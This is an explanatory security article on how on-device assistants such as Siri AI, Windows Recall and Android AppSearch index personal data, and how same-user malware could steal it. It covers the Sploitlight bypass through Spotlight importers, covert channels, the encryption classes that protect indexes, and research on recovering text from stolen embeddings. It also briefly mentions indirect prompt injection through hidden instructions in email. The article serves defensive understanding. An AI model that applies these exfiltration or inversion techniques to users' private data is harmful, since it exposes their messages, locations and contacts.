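# Data exfiltration from on-device AI features through local indexing and search components

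## What is a personal search index, and who might steal from it?

A personal search index is a store that software on a phone or computer builds from the owner's files, messages, photos and activity, so that other software can search them quickly. Spotlight, the search tool on Apple's Macs, has kept one since 2005. AI assistants now use these indexes to answer questions about the owner's life. The programs that build and serve an index can read data that ordinary programs cannot, so a flaw in one of them can expose private data to other software on the same device.

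A typical question is when a relative's flight lands. Apple staged a demonstration of this question in June 2024 to show what its voice assistant, Siri, would soon do. In *Today, Apple Fixed Siri*, the journalist David Pogue (pogueman, 2026) recalls that Siri found the flight in an email from the presenter's mother, checked its progress online and gave the new landing time. The technology site EFTM (2026) describes a version in which the arrival time appears only in a text message from a few days earlier, and the user doesn't have to remember where it is.

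Apple took two years to deliver the feature. Apple (2026) announced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026, and it reached iPhones that September as a beta with a waitlist, as Ahmed (2026), in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*, describes. It does find things. The tester behind Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) asked an early version what he had said he would cook for a group breakfast, and it produced his own text from a group chat, with the source. (It also counted two computers in a spreadsheet that lists 49.)

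An assistant cannot open years of messages, emails and photos each time someone asks it something, so other software has to read them beforehand and store a record of what they contain.

### Searching by word

Suppose a phone holds three messages:

1. "Mum lands Friday at six"
2. "Mum loved the dinner"
3. "Rent is due Friday"

Without an index, a program looking for "Friday" has to read every message from start to finish. This is fine for three messages but impractical for a few hundred thousand. To build an inverted index, the program reads the messages once, in advance, and lists which messages contain each word. For the three messages, the index has eight entries after leaving out "at", "the" and "is", which appear nearly everywhere.

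| Word | Messages |
|---|---|
| mum | 1, 2 |
| lands | 1 |
| friday | 1, 3 |
| six | 1 |
| loved | 2 |
| dinner | 2 |
| rent | 3 |
| due | 3 |

A search for "mum friday" looks up two rows and keeps whatever appears in both. Only message 1 does.

Spotlight seems to work along these lines. Apple documents little of the design, so hoakley (2025), in *A deeper dive into Spotlight indexes*, had to piece much of it together from Apple's patents. In that account, Spotlight splits text into words, may drop the most common ones, and may reduce the rest to their stems, so that "lands" and "landing" share an entry. Each entry points to the places where the word occurs. Indexing usually happens within a second or two of the user saving a file.

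### Searching by meaning

Word search fails when the query and the text use different words. The query "When does my mother's plane arrive?" shares no words with "Mum lands Friday at six", so a search of the table above finds nothing.

A semantic index avoids this problem by comparing meanings, usually with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, produced by a model trained to give similar items similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a single number rarely means anything a person could name. This simplified example uses only two, one for how much a text concerns family and one for how much it concerns dates and times. The question about the plane might be (0.8, 0.6). Each list here has length 1 when drawn as an arrow (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so a program can measure how closely two arrows point the same way by multiplying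 the matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

| Message | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mum lands Friday at six | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Mum loved the dinner | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| Rent is due Friday | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

The right message scores highest even though it shares no words with the question. The assistant can then pass the message's text to a language model, which writes the reply. Because every message gets a score, this kind of search always has a "best" result, even when nothing on the phone answers the question.

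MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* reports that Apple's new Siri relies on a semantic index. It gives sample questions about a flight's confirmation number, a lease that a landlord emailed and a door code that a friend texted. Apple did not explain in its announcement how the index scores items, so the arithmetic above illustrates the general method, not Apple's formula.

Both kinds of search need a program that reads everything before anyone searches. The program cannot predict which items someone will look for later, so it processes the door code along with the rest.

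### Why an index is worth more than a file

An index covers many sources at once, so a thief who copies it can learn more than a single document would reveal. MacDailyNews' *Your Mac and iphone are building a private search engine* (2026) lists documents, emails, messages, photos, notes and contacts among what Spotlight catalogues, and Siri can use the same catalogue. A thief can also learn a good deal without the originals. Someone who obtained only the eight-row table could work out that message 1 contains "mum", "lands", "friday" and "six", which is practically the whole message.

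Indexing software also adds information that its owner never wrote down. It can recognise the text in a photograph, so a snapshot of a letter becomes searchable as words. It can work out who is in a picture. In 2025 Microsoft's security researchers found a way to read protected files on a Mac through Spotlight, and Microsoft's *Sploitlight* (2025) sets out what an attacker could learn from the databases that Apple's Photos app and Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, keep about a picture library:

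- where and when the user took each picture, which can amount to a record of their movements
- which faces the software has recognised, sometimes with names from the user's contacts
- labels for what the pictures show, such as "beach" or "document"
- past searches in the Photos app

A leak on a Mac could also reveal things about the owner's iPhone, because face tags and other metadata (information about a file, such as its date or place) sync between devices that share an account on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. These databases are separate from Spotlight's own index, so Microsoft's list is not an inventory of Spotlight, but it does show what software gathers when it prepares a photo library for searching.

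Information about a file can remain on a device after the user deletes the file. Microsoft found that the Photos databases could still hold metadata on recently deleted pictures. For Spotlight, hoakley reports that entries for a deleted file stay in the index until its next cleanup. How long that takes is hard to establish, because the system's logs contain little detail and the explanation is based partly on patents.

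### How an operating system keeps programs apart

Whether anyone can steal this material depends on how the operating system separates one program from another.

A process is a running program with its own area of memory that other processes cannot normally read. A daemon is a process that runs in the background with no window of its own. Apple's *About Daemons and Services* (2016) lists coordinating access to a shared database as one use for a daemon. A search index fits that description well, because one daemon maintains it and many programs query it.

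Those programs get their answers by sending messages. The search box sends a request to the daemon, and the daemon sends back results, so the search box never opens the index. Apple's *XPC*, the documentation for one of the company's messaging systems, says this approach also improves security because developers can split a job among several processes and give each one narrower access. That protection depends on the receiving process checking who sent a request and what that sender is allowed to receive.

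A sandbox is a set of rules about what a process may read, write or contact, and the operating system enforces them. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* presents sandboxing as a way to limit the harm an attacker can do through a flawed app. Apple requires sandboxing for apps in its App Store, but Macs also run plenty of software from elsewhere that has no sandbox.

An entitlement, by contrast, grants a process a permission. It is tied to the program's digital signature, so a program cannot give itself a new one. Apple's own daemons use entitlements to do specific privileged jobs without full control of the machine.

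The last of these controls is the user's consent. On a Mac, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) manages this consent and shows the pop-ups that ask whether an app may use the camera or see the user's photos. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) lists contacts, calendars, location and the files in the desktop, downloads and documents folders among the data that TCC protects. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that a user can also express intent without a pop-up, for example by choosing where to save a file in the save dialog. A user can also grant an app Full Disk Access, which lets it read nearly all of their files, including most protected ones.

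### The attacker

The attacker already has software running on the device. It might be a free tool that renames photos as advertised but also tries to collect private data. The software runs with the logged-in user's ordinary rights and has neither an administrator password nor permission to read the data the attacker wants. Security people call this same-user malware. Microsoft's researchers assumed this kind of attacker, and Apple's notice about the flaw they found, as reported by SecurityWeek, described the risk in similar terms: "An app may be able to access sensitive user data."

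How much hostile software can read depends on the operating system. On older desktop systems, any program the user started could open any file the user could open, so a user with hostile software on their computer had little left to protect. Since macOS 10.15, Mac apps have needed the user's consent to read files in the desktop, documents and downloads folders, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Without that consent, the photo tool can run but cannot open protected pictures. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can still open most of its user's documents, so an index matters mainly for what it adds to them.

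The photo tool can request access to the user's messages, but this triggers a pop-up, and the user may wonder why a photo tool needs them. Or it can try to get the data from a program that already has access. The indexing worker, the system process that opens files to index them, is a natural target because it routinely reads protected files without triggering a pop-up.

The tool's author can therefore try to get two things, the finished index and the worker's access to the original files. That access can yield the files' complete contents, not just notes on them. Microsoft's researchers used it to read the Photos databases, which other software had already organised for searching.

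A thief who picks up an unlocked phone, or an intruder with administrator rights, faces different defences. So does a stranger who has no software on the device but hides instructions in an email, hoping the assistant will follow them. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* discusses this last attack, known as indirect prompt injection.

### Crossing between processes, and leaving the device

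Stealing the data takes two steps. The contents must move from a process that is allowed to read them to one that isn't, and then from the device to the attacker. Security writers often use "exfiltration" for either step. Microsoft, for example, describes a file's contents as exfiltrated when they have only reached a log on the same Mac.

The hard part is getting the data from one process to the other, and most of the research concerns it. The worker can read a protected file, but its sandbox leaves it very few places to write the contents. The attacker's program can freely write files and contact servers, but it cannot read the protected file. If anything at all passes from the worker to the attacker's program, the separation fails. In the leak that Microsoft found, a plug-in running inside the worker copied a file's contents into the system log. Objective-See, a Mac security site, points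 out that a program with no access to the file could then read the contents there.

The channel can leak data even if it carries only one bit at a time. If the worker can only trigger one of two harmless-looking events, and the attacker's program can see which, each event carries one bit, a 0 or a 1. "Mum lands Friday at six" has 23 characters, including spaces, so at eight bits per character it needs 184 events, which a computer can get through in well under a second. A covert channel is anything used this way that nobody meant to carry information, and a sandbox that blocks files and network connections may overlook several.

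After that, getting the data off the device is usually easy. An app outside the sandbox can contact a server on the internet without asking the user, as ordinary apps do to fetch updates or sync settings. Apple says that the index is stored locally and that neither Apple nor the user's other devices receive it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Spotlight Indexing Can Take Days After an Update* (2026). That assurance covers only what Apple's own software does with the index, so it offers no protection once the photo tool has the contents and uploads them. A company that monitors its network might notice a strange upload, but a few kilobytes of text over an encrypted connection look much like an app checking for a new version.

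## How does an on-device assistant find and use personal data?

An assistant on an Apple device answers questions about the user's personal data by searching an index that the system updates in the background. Spotlight, Apple's search system, reads ordinary files into the index, and apps supply content from their own databases, such as messages and notes. When the user asks a question, a language model writes a search query, Spotlight runs it, and the model writes a reply from the results.

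Apple rebuilt its search infrastructure for iOS 27 and macOS 27, released on 14 September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the new index adds content as the user creates it. MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the same infrastructure now serves Spotlight, Photos and Mail, and that each device reindexes its contents after the update. Reindexing can take hours or even days, according to an Apple support document covered in 9to5Mac's *Apple says these three things can speed up the new Spotlight indexing*. The best public accounts of the internal steps date from 2025, before the rebuild, so some details may have changed.

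### From a saved file to an index entry

Suppose the mother in the earlier example emails her itinerary, and the user saves it on a Mac as a document. In hoakley's account, the file goes through five steps:

1. The file system notes the change in a log that it keeps for each volume (a disk, or a section of one that the system treats as a disk).
2. The logging service notifies Spotlight, whose metadata server, a daemon, coordinates the rest of the work.
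3. An indexing worker checks what kind of file it has received and looks for the matching importer, a plug-in that tells the indexing system how to extract text and metadata from that kind of file.
4. The worker runs the importer, which extracts the contents.
5. Spotlight adds the extracted material to the index on the same volume.

The worker collects the text on the page, along with dates, keywords, copyright notices and the details that a camera embeds in a photo.

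Apple supplies importers for common formats, and an installed app can add its own, so third-party code can run inside a worker process with unusually wide access. Bar Or, Fossaceca and Wilson, the researchers behind the Spotlight leak that Microsoft published, reported in their 2025 conference talk *(Sploit)Lights, Camera, Action!* that the worker's entitlements amount to Full Disk Access and also cover contacts, calendars and reminders. A sandbox is supposed to prevent misuse of that access.

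Two readers of hoakley's article measured their finished indexes at 2.8 GB on a laptop, 1.7 GB on a desktop Mac holding about a terabyte of data, and 5.4 GB on a third machine. Spotlight puts new entries in temporary tables and later merges them into more permanent ones. Each volume has its own index, so an external drive carries a searchable record of its contents with it.

The index also has gaps. The Eclectic Light Company reports that Spotlight had failed to index the contents of certain plain-text files since macOS Mojave (2018), and that macOS 27.0 fixed the bug. The fix improves search, but it also means that an upgrade can add text that had been missing from the index for years, without the user opening or editing the files.

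### Content that apps hand over

A text message such as "Mum lands Friday at six" is stored as a row in the Messages app's database. Because that database changes all day, a file importer is a poor way to index it. Apps instead use Core Spotlight, which lets them submit individual items to an index. Apple calls this donating content. Each item has an identifier, so that the app can find the original again, and attributes such as a title, a date or a place.

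Apple's developer talk *LLM search using Core Spotlight* (2026) uses a hiking app as its example. The app donates every trail's name and location to the index. For trails the user has walked, it also donates the date and the user's notes about how the hike went. The index therefore holds personal notes alongside public information about the trails.

A test described in The Eclectic Light Company's *Core Spotlight in action* (2026) shows how the two routes differ on a Mac. The test was a search for a term that appeared in the Notes app. Notes and the main Spotlight search both found it. The Finder's search uses only the index of files on the volume, so it could not look inside Notes and found one unrelated document. The main Spotlight search succeeded because it queries many sources at once, including apps, folders, web suggestions, the dictionary and the separate indexes of individual apps.

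A daemon, the Core Spotlight service, serves this donated content. Bar Or and colleagues describe it as feeding Spotlight's "knowledge" to Siri and Apple Intelligence. Apple says that Siri's understanding of personal context extends to other companies' apps if they integrate with Spotlight. Data from a user's banking, health or dating app could therefore end up in the same catalogue as their email, depending on what the app's developer chooses to donate.

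Developers can donate content to the index in two ways. The older method submits a searchable item, and the newer one describes an "entity", a structured object such as a trail or a booking that Siri can also act on. While testing macOS 27, a developer found that Spotlight showed his content only if he used the newer method. The older method had still saved the content, and his app could retrieve it with its own query (Axel, *macOS 27*). This is one bug report about a test version, but it suggests that people who check their exposure by typing into the search box may miss items that are in the index but don't appear in the results.

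Users and developers have some control over what goes into the index. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, describes a list of excluded apps whose donated information Siri may not use for personalisation. Each exclusion applies to a whole app. Someone asked on Apple's developer forum, in *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, whether a developer could keep single items or fields from Siri, and whether the index clears when a user signs out. Neither question had been answered by June 2026. A developer can always leave an item out of the donation, but this makes the item impossible to find.

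### What the semantic index adds

In the hiking app, a semantic index can match a question about happy hikes with a note that contains only "best day in months". Spotlight combines semantic search with structured search over dates, people and places, so the user can also ask about happy hikes last spring.

Several models help rank the results. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) inventoried the machine-learning models in Apple's operating systems. They counted 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. Of these, 27 were for ranking Spotlight results, more than for any other purpose except voice services. The inventory predates iOS 27.

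Apple explains that some of the indexed material, including the main text of an item, is in a compact form that software can search but a language model cannot read. Spotlight therefore gives the app the identifiers of the matching items, and the app returns the full originals. The app can also add details that it never donated to the index. During retrieval, the content thus exists in readable form in at least three places: the app's own database, the process that passes the item along, and the model's input.

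It would be a mistake to treat the compact form as protection against theft. Apple presents it as a limit on what a language model can read, and a thief has other tools. Suppose that an index records where in a message each word occurs, as many inverted indexes do. For "Mum lands Friday at six", it would hold:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| friday | 3 |
| lands | 2 |
| mum | 1 |
| six | 5 |

Sorting the words by position gives "mum lands friday … six", with a gap where the index dropped "at". Apple hasn't published its index format, so rebuilding text from the real index could be harder than in this example.

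### How the system orchestrator builds an answer

Besides finding the message, the assistant may need to read what is on the screen, fetch something from the web or carry out an action in an app. Apple calls the software that coordinates these tasks the system orchestrator. According to MacStories, it works with the user's request, personal context, the contents of the screen, app actions and knowledge of the world.

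Scientific American describes a June 2026 demonstration in which an Apple presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule online, suggested dishes from the two competing countries, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages, and drafted an invitation with the menu to send to a group chat. The remark about cookies ended up in a new message to other people, a use nobody could have foreseen when the Messages app donated it.

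Apple hasn't published the exact text that Siri's model receives. Its developer talk does explain how a model searches the index of a single app, and Siri probably follows a similar pattern over many apps. For the question "When does my mum land?" it would go roughly like this:

1. The model recognises that it needs personal data and generates a query, such as messages from a certain contact about a flight.
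2. Software that knows the user's contacts works out who "my mum" is.
3. Spotlight runs the query and returns a description of the matching items.
4. The app supplies the full text of those items if the model needs it.
5. The model reads the results and either searches again or writes the reply.

For questions that involve arithmetic, such as how many miles someone has walked each month, the model can use Spotlight to do the calculation and return only a table. This saves space in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The model also receives less of the underlying data, although Apple presents the approach as a way to improve efficiency.

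By the end, the model's input could contain something like the following. The entries are an illustration.

| Part of the input | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "When does my mum land?" | The user |
| Personal context | "Mum lands Friday at six" | Spotlight and the Messages app |
| Screen contents | A calendar open at Friday | The app in front of the user |
| Available actions | Create an event, send a message | Apps that offer actions to Siri |
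| Outside information | The flight is 20 minutes late | The web |

Data from sources that the operating system normally keeps separate is now in one place, and the assistant can use all of it in a single reply.

Apple says that the orchestrator, the Spotlight index and the catalogue of app actions work entirely on the device, but the language model may run on a server. Apple has two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 20 billion that uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Harder tasks go to models on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process requests without keeping the data. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding tasks, including those that use tools repeatedly, go to Private Cloud Compute servers in Google's data centres.

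Even the decision to use personal data may come from a server. According to Apple's Siri privacy notice, Private Cloud Compute may analyse a request to determine whether the answer should come from the device, the web or the user's apps. The orchestrator could still run on the device if the server only recommends a plan and the device carries it out, but Apple hasn't explained how the work is divided between them. Keeping the index on the device doesn't guarantee that passages retrieved from it stay there.

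### The Windows and Android equivalents

Microsoft offers two separate systems on Copilot+ PCs, its label for Windows computers with a fast built-in processor for AI models. One improves ordinary file search and is the closest counterpart to Spotlight's semantic search over files. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that Windows would combine its traditional word index with a semantic index of documents and images, so that users would no longer need to remember a file's name or exact words. The models run on the PC and work without an internet connection.

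The other system, Recall, saves a picture of the screen every few seconds when something has changed, if the user has turned it on. It extracts the text from each picture and lets the user search the results by description. It doesn't need importers or donations from apps, and it can record anything the user looks at, including a message in a web browser that no app on the PC saved as a file.

Microsoft described the parts of the redesigned Recall in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024). A snapshot store holds the pictures with metadata such as the time, the window's title and how long the user spent in an app. A semantic index holds vectors (embeddings) that represent the images and text. A background service saves new snapshots and handles queries, and a separate program shows the timeline to the user. Microsoft acknowledges that the vectors may refer to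 private information, so it encrypts them as well as the pictures.

Windows file search covers a document from years ago even if the user has never opened it on that PC. Recall covers only what was on the screen after the user switched it on, but it can retain a version of a page or chat that no longer exists anywhere else.

Android's closer counterpart to Core Spotlight is AppSearch, a search library. According to Google's documentation, developers can store the index in their app's own storage or, since Android 12, use a central index that the operating system manages. Content in the central index can appear in the system's search screens unless the developer opts out, and an app can also share it with other specified apps. AppSearch began with word search, and later versions can also compare embeddings.

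Phone makers build their assistants on such stores. Google's Magic Cue, introduced with the Pixel 10 phones in August 2025, draws on sources such as Gmail, Calendar, Messages and screenshots to offer information before the user asks. In Google's example, a flight booking appears when the user phones the airline. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, introduced in January 2025, have a Personal Data Engine that runs on the phone and analyses the owner's habits and preferences to support photo search and a daily briefing. Both companies have published much less about the stores behind these features than Microsoft has about Recall.

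### What the process leaves on disk

These features produce other records besides the search index. Bar Or and colleagues point out that Apple Intelligence processes data on the device and depends on cached results, which software saves to avoid computing them again. Their main example is photo tags. They also list databases elsewhere on a Mac that an attacker with the indexing worker's access could read, including those that hold chats, email and the Weather app's location data.

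Each record has a different program in charge of it:

| Record | Program in charge | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Index of files on a volume | Spotlight's metadata server | Words and metadata from documents |
| Index of donated content | Core Spotlight service | Notes, messages and other app content |
| Photo database | Photos | Places, dates, faces, events, past searches |
| Activity log | A system service | What the user did on the device |
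| Saved location | Weather | Where the user is |
| Cached summaries | The feature that wrote them | The gist of an email or notification |
| Assistant history | Siri | Past questions and replies |
| Snapshots, text and vectors | Windows Recall | Whatever was on the screen |

Apple says that the device keeps a record of the user's interactions with Siri and may use it to personalise later ones. If the user has Siri AI and iCloud, conversations in the Siri app also sync between devices, encrypted so that Apple cannot read them. This history deserves more attention than it usually gets because a saved conversation contains answers already picked out and written in full sentences, while an index entry contains only information that could be used in an answer.

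Privacy tools can also create more personal data. Apple offers an optional report of the requests a device has sent to Private Cloud Compute, which the user can export as a file. The report helps people check Apple's promises, but the exported file is another record of their requests that they may forget to delete.

To get a sense of scale, suppose the owner of an iPhone and a Mac receives the message "Mum lands Friday at six", and messages, photos and Siri conversations sync between the two devices. Apple says devices do not share their indexes, so each must build its own.

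| Event | On the iPhone | On the Mac | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Text, word entries, embedding | Text, word entries, embedding | 6 |
| The user asks Siri about the flight | Saved conversation | Saved conversation | 8 |
| The user takes a screenshot of the chat | Picture, recognised text | Picture, recognised text | 12 |

The total of 12 counts all the word entries for the message as one item and excludes backups, notifications, summaries and anything held only briefly in memory. Only two of the 12 are the message as Messages stores it. If the user deletes the message, the screenshot and the Siri conversation remain because other programs store them as separate items. The message's index entries should be removed, but at least for deleted files, Spotlight keeps the entries until its next cleanup.

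Recall can increase the count faster. If the user leaves the chat open on a Windows PC while new messages arrive, and Recall saves five snapshots with the message in view, the PC stores five pictures, five passages of extracted text and at least five vectors, for a total of at least 15 items from a message the user may have read once.

### Whether a stolen embedding gives away the text

Most of the records above contain readable words or pictures, but nobody can read a message by looking at the several hundred numbers in its embedding. Experiments since 2023 have given developers less reason to hope that a leaked database of embeddings would be fairly harmless.

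An attacker who can run the same embedding model can test guesses about the text behind a stolen embedding. In the simplified example from the start, "Mum lands Friday at six" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the attacker has stolen only those two numbers. The guess "Mum loved the dinner" scores 0.60 against them, "Rent is due Friday" scores 0.80, and "When does my mother's plane arrive?" scores 0.96. The right text will score 1, so the attacker can tell which guesses are closer without seeing the message. Many unrelated sentences would also score 1 against two numbers, but far fewer would match an embedding with hundreds of numbers.

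Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained one model to guess the text from its embedding, and another to correct the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the stolen one. A single guess did poorly, but after many rounds of correction the system recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of a word, so 32 tokens is about two sentences). On clinical notes, it recovered 26% of the texts exactly but 89% of the patients' full names. The 89% figure matters more for a privacy assessment, because a thief seldom needs the exact text.

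Passages of 32 tokens make the attack easier, but text messages are often even shorter. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and found that success depended heavily on the length of the text. The attack even recovered strings that resembled passwords, which have no meaning for an embedding to capture. Adding random noise to the embeddings reduced the leak, as did quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. Many search systems already quantise their embeddings to save space, so a real index might resist the attack somewhat better than a research dataset does.

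The original method needed a great deal of preparation. The attacker had to embed millions of passages with the victim's model and train a separate inversion system for it. Later work in 2025 removed much of that burden:

- Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, learned to convert embeddings from an unfamiliar model into ones that their own system could decode. About 1,000 examples of texts with their embeddings were enough for the method to reach its best results, and a single example allowed a partial reconstruction.
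- Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, did away with training for each embedding model. Their method searches for text whose embedding matches the stolen one. It recovers the main information in a text more reliably than the exact wording.
- Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, assumed that the attacker has only a pile of embeddings from an unknown model, with no matching texts and no way to run the model. They translated the embeddings into the format of a known model. For some pairs of models, they could then extract information from as many as 80% of the documents in a collection of company emails.

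Attacks that require less prior knowledge tend to produce less exact results. For methods that recover only the gist, "A relative arrives by plane on Friday" would count as a success, and it would be enough to tell a burglar when a house will be empty.

In these experiments, researchers embedded collections of text with general-purpose models and attacked the results, rather than using the index of a phone or PC. No one appears to have published a test on embeddings taken from Spotlight, Windows file search, Recall or Android's central index. Such a test would involve unknown models, compression and the vendor's format, so it's hard to predict the recovery rate from the laboratory figures.

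Obtaining the embedding model may not be very difficult on Apple devices, because a semantic index that works offline needs its model on the device. Agyemang and colleagues found that 368 of the 1,137 model files they collected from Apple software stored their learned parameters unencrypted, and they converted 155 models into a format that ordinary research tools could run. They then tested the models for speed, crashes, tampering and errors under hostile input. They did not try to invert an index, and their results do not show that the model behind Spotlight's embeddings is among those they could run.

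An attacker who has already broken into an Apple index may not need to invert embeddings, because the same flaw often exposes the word entries and the original messages. Inversion becomes useful when embeddings are easier to steal than text, for instance if an app encrypts its messages but leaves the embeddings unprotected, or if the embeddings remain after the user deletes the messages. An app that builds its own semantic index can easily leave embeddings unprotected, because its developer has to remember to give them the same protection as the text.

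## What is meant to keep indexed data from other programs?

An operating system has to let its indexing software read nearly everything while keeping the same data from other programs. Apple, Microsoft and Google do this with different combinations of permission checks, sandboxes and encryption. Each measure works against only some attackers. Encryption, for example, can stop a thief from reading the data on a stolen laptop, but it doesn't stop a program that runs while the owner is logged in.

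### TCC and its two databases

On a Mac, TCC checks whether a program may use a particular kind of protected data at the moment the program tries to use it. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* traces the steps. Suppose the photo-renaming tool tries to read the user's contacts:

1. The tool calls Apple's code for reading contacts, and that code asks the TCC daemon whether the tool has permission.
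2. If the tool has never tried to read contacts before, the daemon shows the user a pop-up.
3. The daemon stores the user's answer and returns it.
4. The next time the tool tries, the daemon returns the stored answer without a pop-up.

A hostile tool could skip Apple's code and open the data directly, so macOS has a second check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel applies one set of sandbox rules to every process, including those with no sandbox of their own. The rules sort files into categories, about 130 in macOS 15.1. Most categories cover the data of one app or system component, such as Safari or FaceTime. The kernel uses the category, the file's location and the program's identity to determine whether opening the file requires the user's consent. If it does, the kernel passes the request to the TCC daemon, as Apple's own code would.

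TCC stores its decisions in two databases, one for the user and one for the whole system. Bar Or and colleagues explain that a program needs Full Disk Access to read either database or to change the user's. System Integrity Protection prevents ordinary software from changing the system-wide database. A program that could edit these databases could give itself any permission without a pop-up, which Bar Or and colleagues call a complete bypass. They reported one in 2022, named powerdir, in which an attacker made macOS use a forged database instead of the user's real one. A partial bypass exposes only some kinds of data, such as location or the documents folder.

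Users have to add an app in the system settings to give it Full Disk Access. Apps can't request it through a pop-up, so users are less likely to grant it by accident. Apple also requires a program to get permission before it controls other apps through the accessibility or automation features, because a program that could press another app's buttons might use that app's access.

TCC protects Spotlight's index files too, although a program with both Full Disk Access and administrator rights can open them.

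The main limit of macOS's Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC) framework is that it controls which programs may open a file but not what happens to the contents afterwards. If a backup app with Full Disk Access copies the user's messages to an unprotected folder, a photo tool can read the copy without the user's consent.

### Entitlements

Some processes never trigger a TCC pop-up because Apple has approved them in advance through entitlements. Any developer can use public entitlements, such as the one for making outgoing network connections. Apple keeps others for its own software, including one that lists the kinds of TCC-protected data a program receives automatically. Safari, for instance, can use the camera and microphone without a TCC check.

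The photo tool can't give itself one of these private entitlements, but it could try to exploit a flaw in a program that has one. Bar Or and colleagues list one such flaw for each year from 2021 to 2025. Three bypassed System Integrity Protection, and the other two, including the 2025 Spotlight leak, bypassed TCC. Microsoft says its researchers found the Spotlight leak while searching for processes with privileged entitlements.

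The indexing worker's entitlements amount to Full Disk Access, and Apple can't easily narrow them because the worker has to index files of any type, wherever the user keeps them.

### System Integrity Protection

System Integrity Protection stops software from altering macOS itself. Before Apple introduced it in 2015, an installer with the user's administrator password ran as root, the account with full control of the machine, and could change any system file. Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac* explains that the protection restricts even root. It makes critical locations read-only for every process and is on by default.

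For the index, this means malware can't replace the importers that come with macOS, which sit in a protected system folder, but it can still add new ones. Bar Or and colleagues point out that a user can install an importer in their own library folder without an administrator password, and that macOS doesn't require the importer to be digitally signed.

System Integrity Protection prevents changes to the system. It does little itself to keep the user's documents private, but the other protections rely on it. If malware could rewrite the TCC daemon or the system-wide database, the user's past refusals would have no effect.

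### The sandbox around the indexing worker

A sandbox is meant to stop a stranger's importer from using the worker's full access. Spotlight's metadata server applies the rules whenever it starts a worker, and they are strict:

- The worker may open only the file that the server has handed to it.
- It may not write to any other file.
- It may not use the network.
- It may not start other programs.

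Wardle (2025), in *[0day] From Spotlight to Apple Intelligence*, quotes the security researcher Csaba Fitzl, who called the result "pretty much locked down". A hostile importer that receives a holiday photo can't browse the documents folder or upload the photo to a server.

These rules don't close every covert channel. Bar Or and colleagues mention bursts of processor activity as one possible signal. Researchers have extracted file contents through log entries and the names of system notifications.

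macOS gives the user one more chance to notice a hostile importer, by showing an alert when software installs one. According to Wardle, the process that shows the alert runs with the user's ordinary rights, so same-user malware can stop it. The alert is more useful against a careless developer than against a determined attacker.

Content that apps donate through Core Spotlight doesn't pass through importers, and a different rule protects it. Apple told developers that each app's donated content goes into a private index on the device, which the user can search in Spotlight but other apps cannot. An app's queries search only its own indexes, so the photo tool can search the photos it has donated but not the texts that Messages has donated. This separation can't apply to the Core Spotlight service itself, because Siri needs the service to find items from many apps.

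### Encryption that depends on the lock

Permission checks only work while the operating system is running. A thief who removes a computer's drive and connects it to another machine can ignore them, but encryption helps protect the data in that case.

An iPhone encrypts each file with its own key. It then protects that key with a second one, the class key, which it shares among all files with the same level of protection. The phone can read a file only while it has the class key in usable form. Apple's *Data Protection classes* describes four levels:

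- **Complete protection.** The class key depends on the user's passcode and on a number built into the device. Shortly after the user locks the phone, the system discards the usable key. This takes about 10 seconds if the phone is set to require the passcode immediately.
- **Protected unless open.** An app can create and write a file while the phone is locked, for example to finish downloading an email attachment. Once the app closes the file, nothing can open it again until the user unlocks the phone.
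- **Protected until first unlock.** The key becomes available when the user first unlocks the phone after a restart, and it stays available when they lock it again.
- **No protection.** The phone can always read the file. The encryption only makes it possible to erase the contents quickly.

Apps choose their protection level, and the default for third-party apps is protection until first unlock. According to Apple's *protectionClasses*, the same default applies to indexes that apps create with Core Spotlight, unless the developer has set a different one for the whole app. Apple's *Adding your app's content to Spotlight indexes* suggests putting more sensitive data, such as contact information, in a second index with complete protection.

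| State of the iPhone | Key for an index with complete protection | Key for an index with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted, not yet unlocked | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Unlocked | Available | Available |
| Locked again for a minute | Unavailable | Available |

A phone stolen from a café table is usually in the last of these states. The thief still has to get past the lock screen or break into the running system some other way, but one who breaks into the running system could read an index with the default protection. Complete protection would prevent this, though an assistant probably couldn't then use the index to answer a question from the lock screen.

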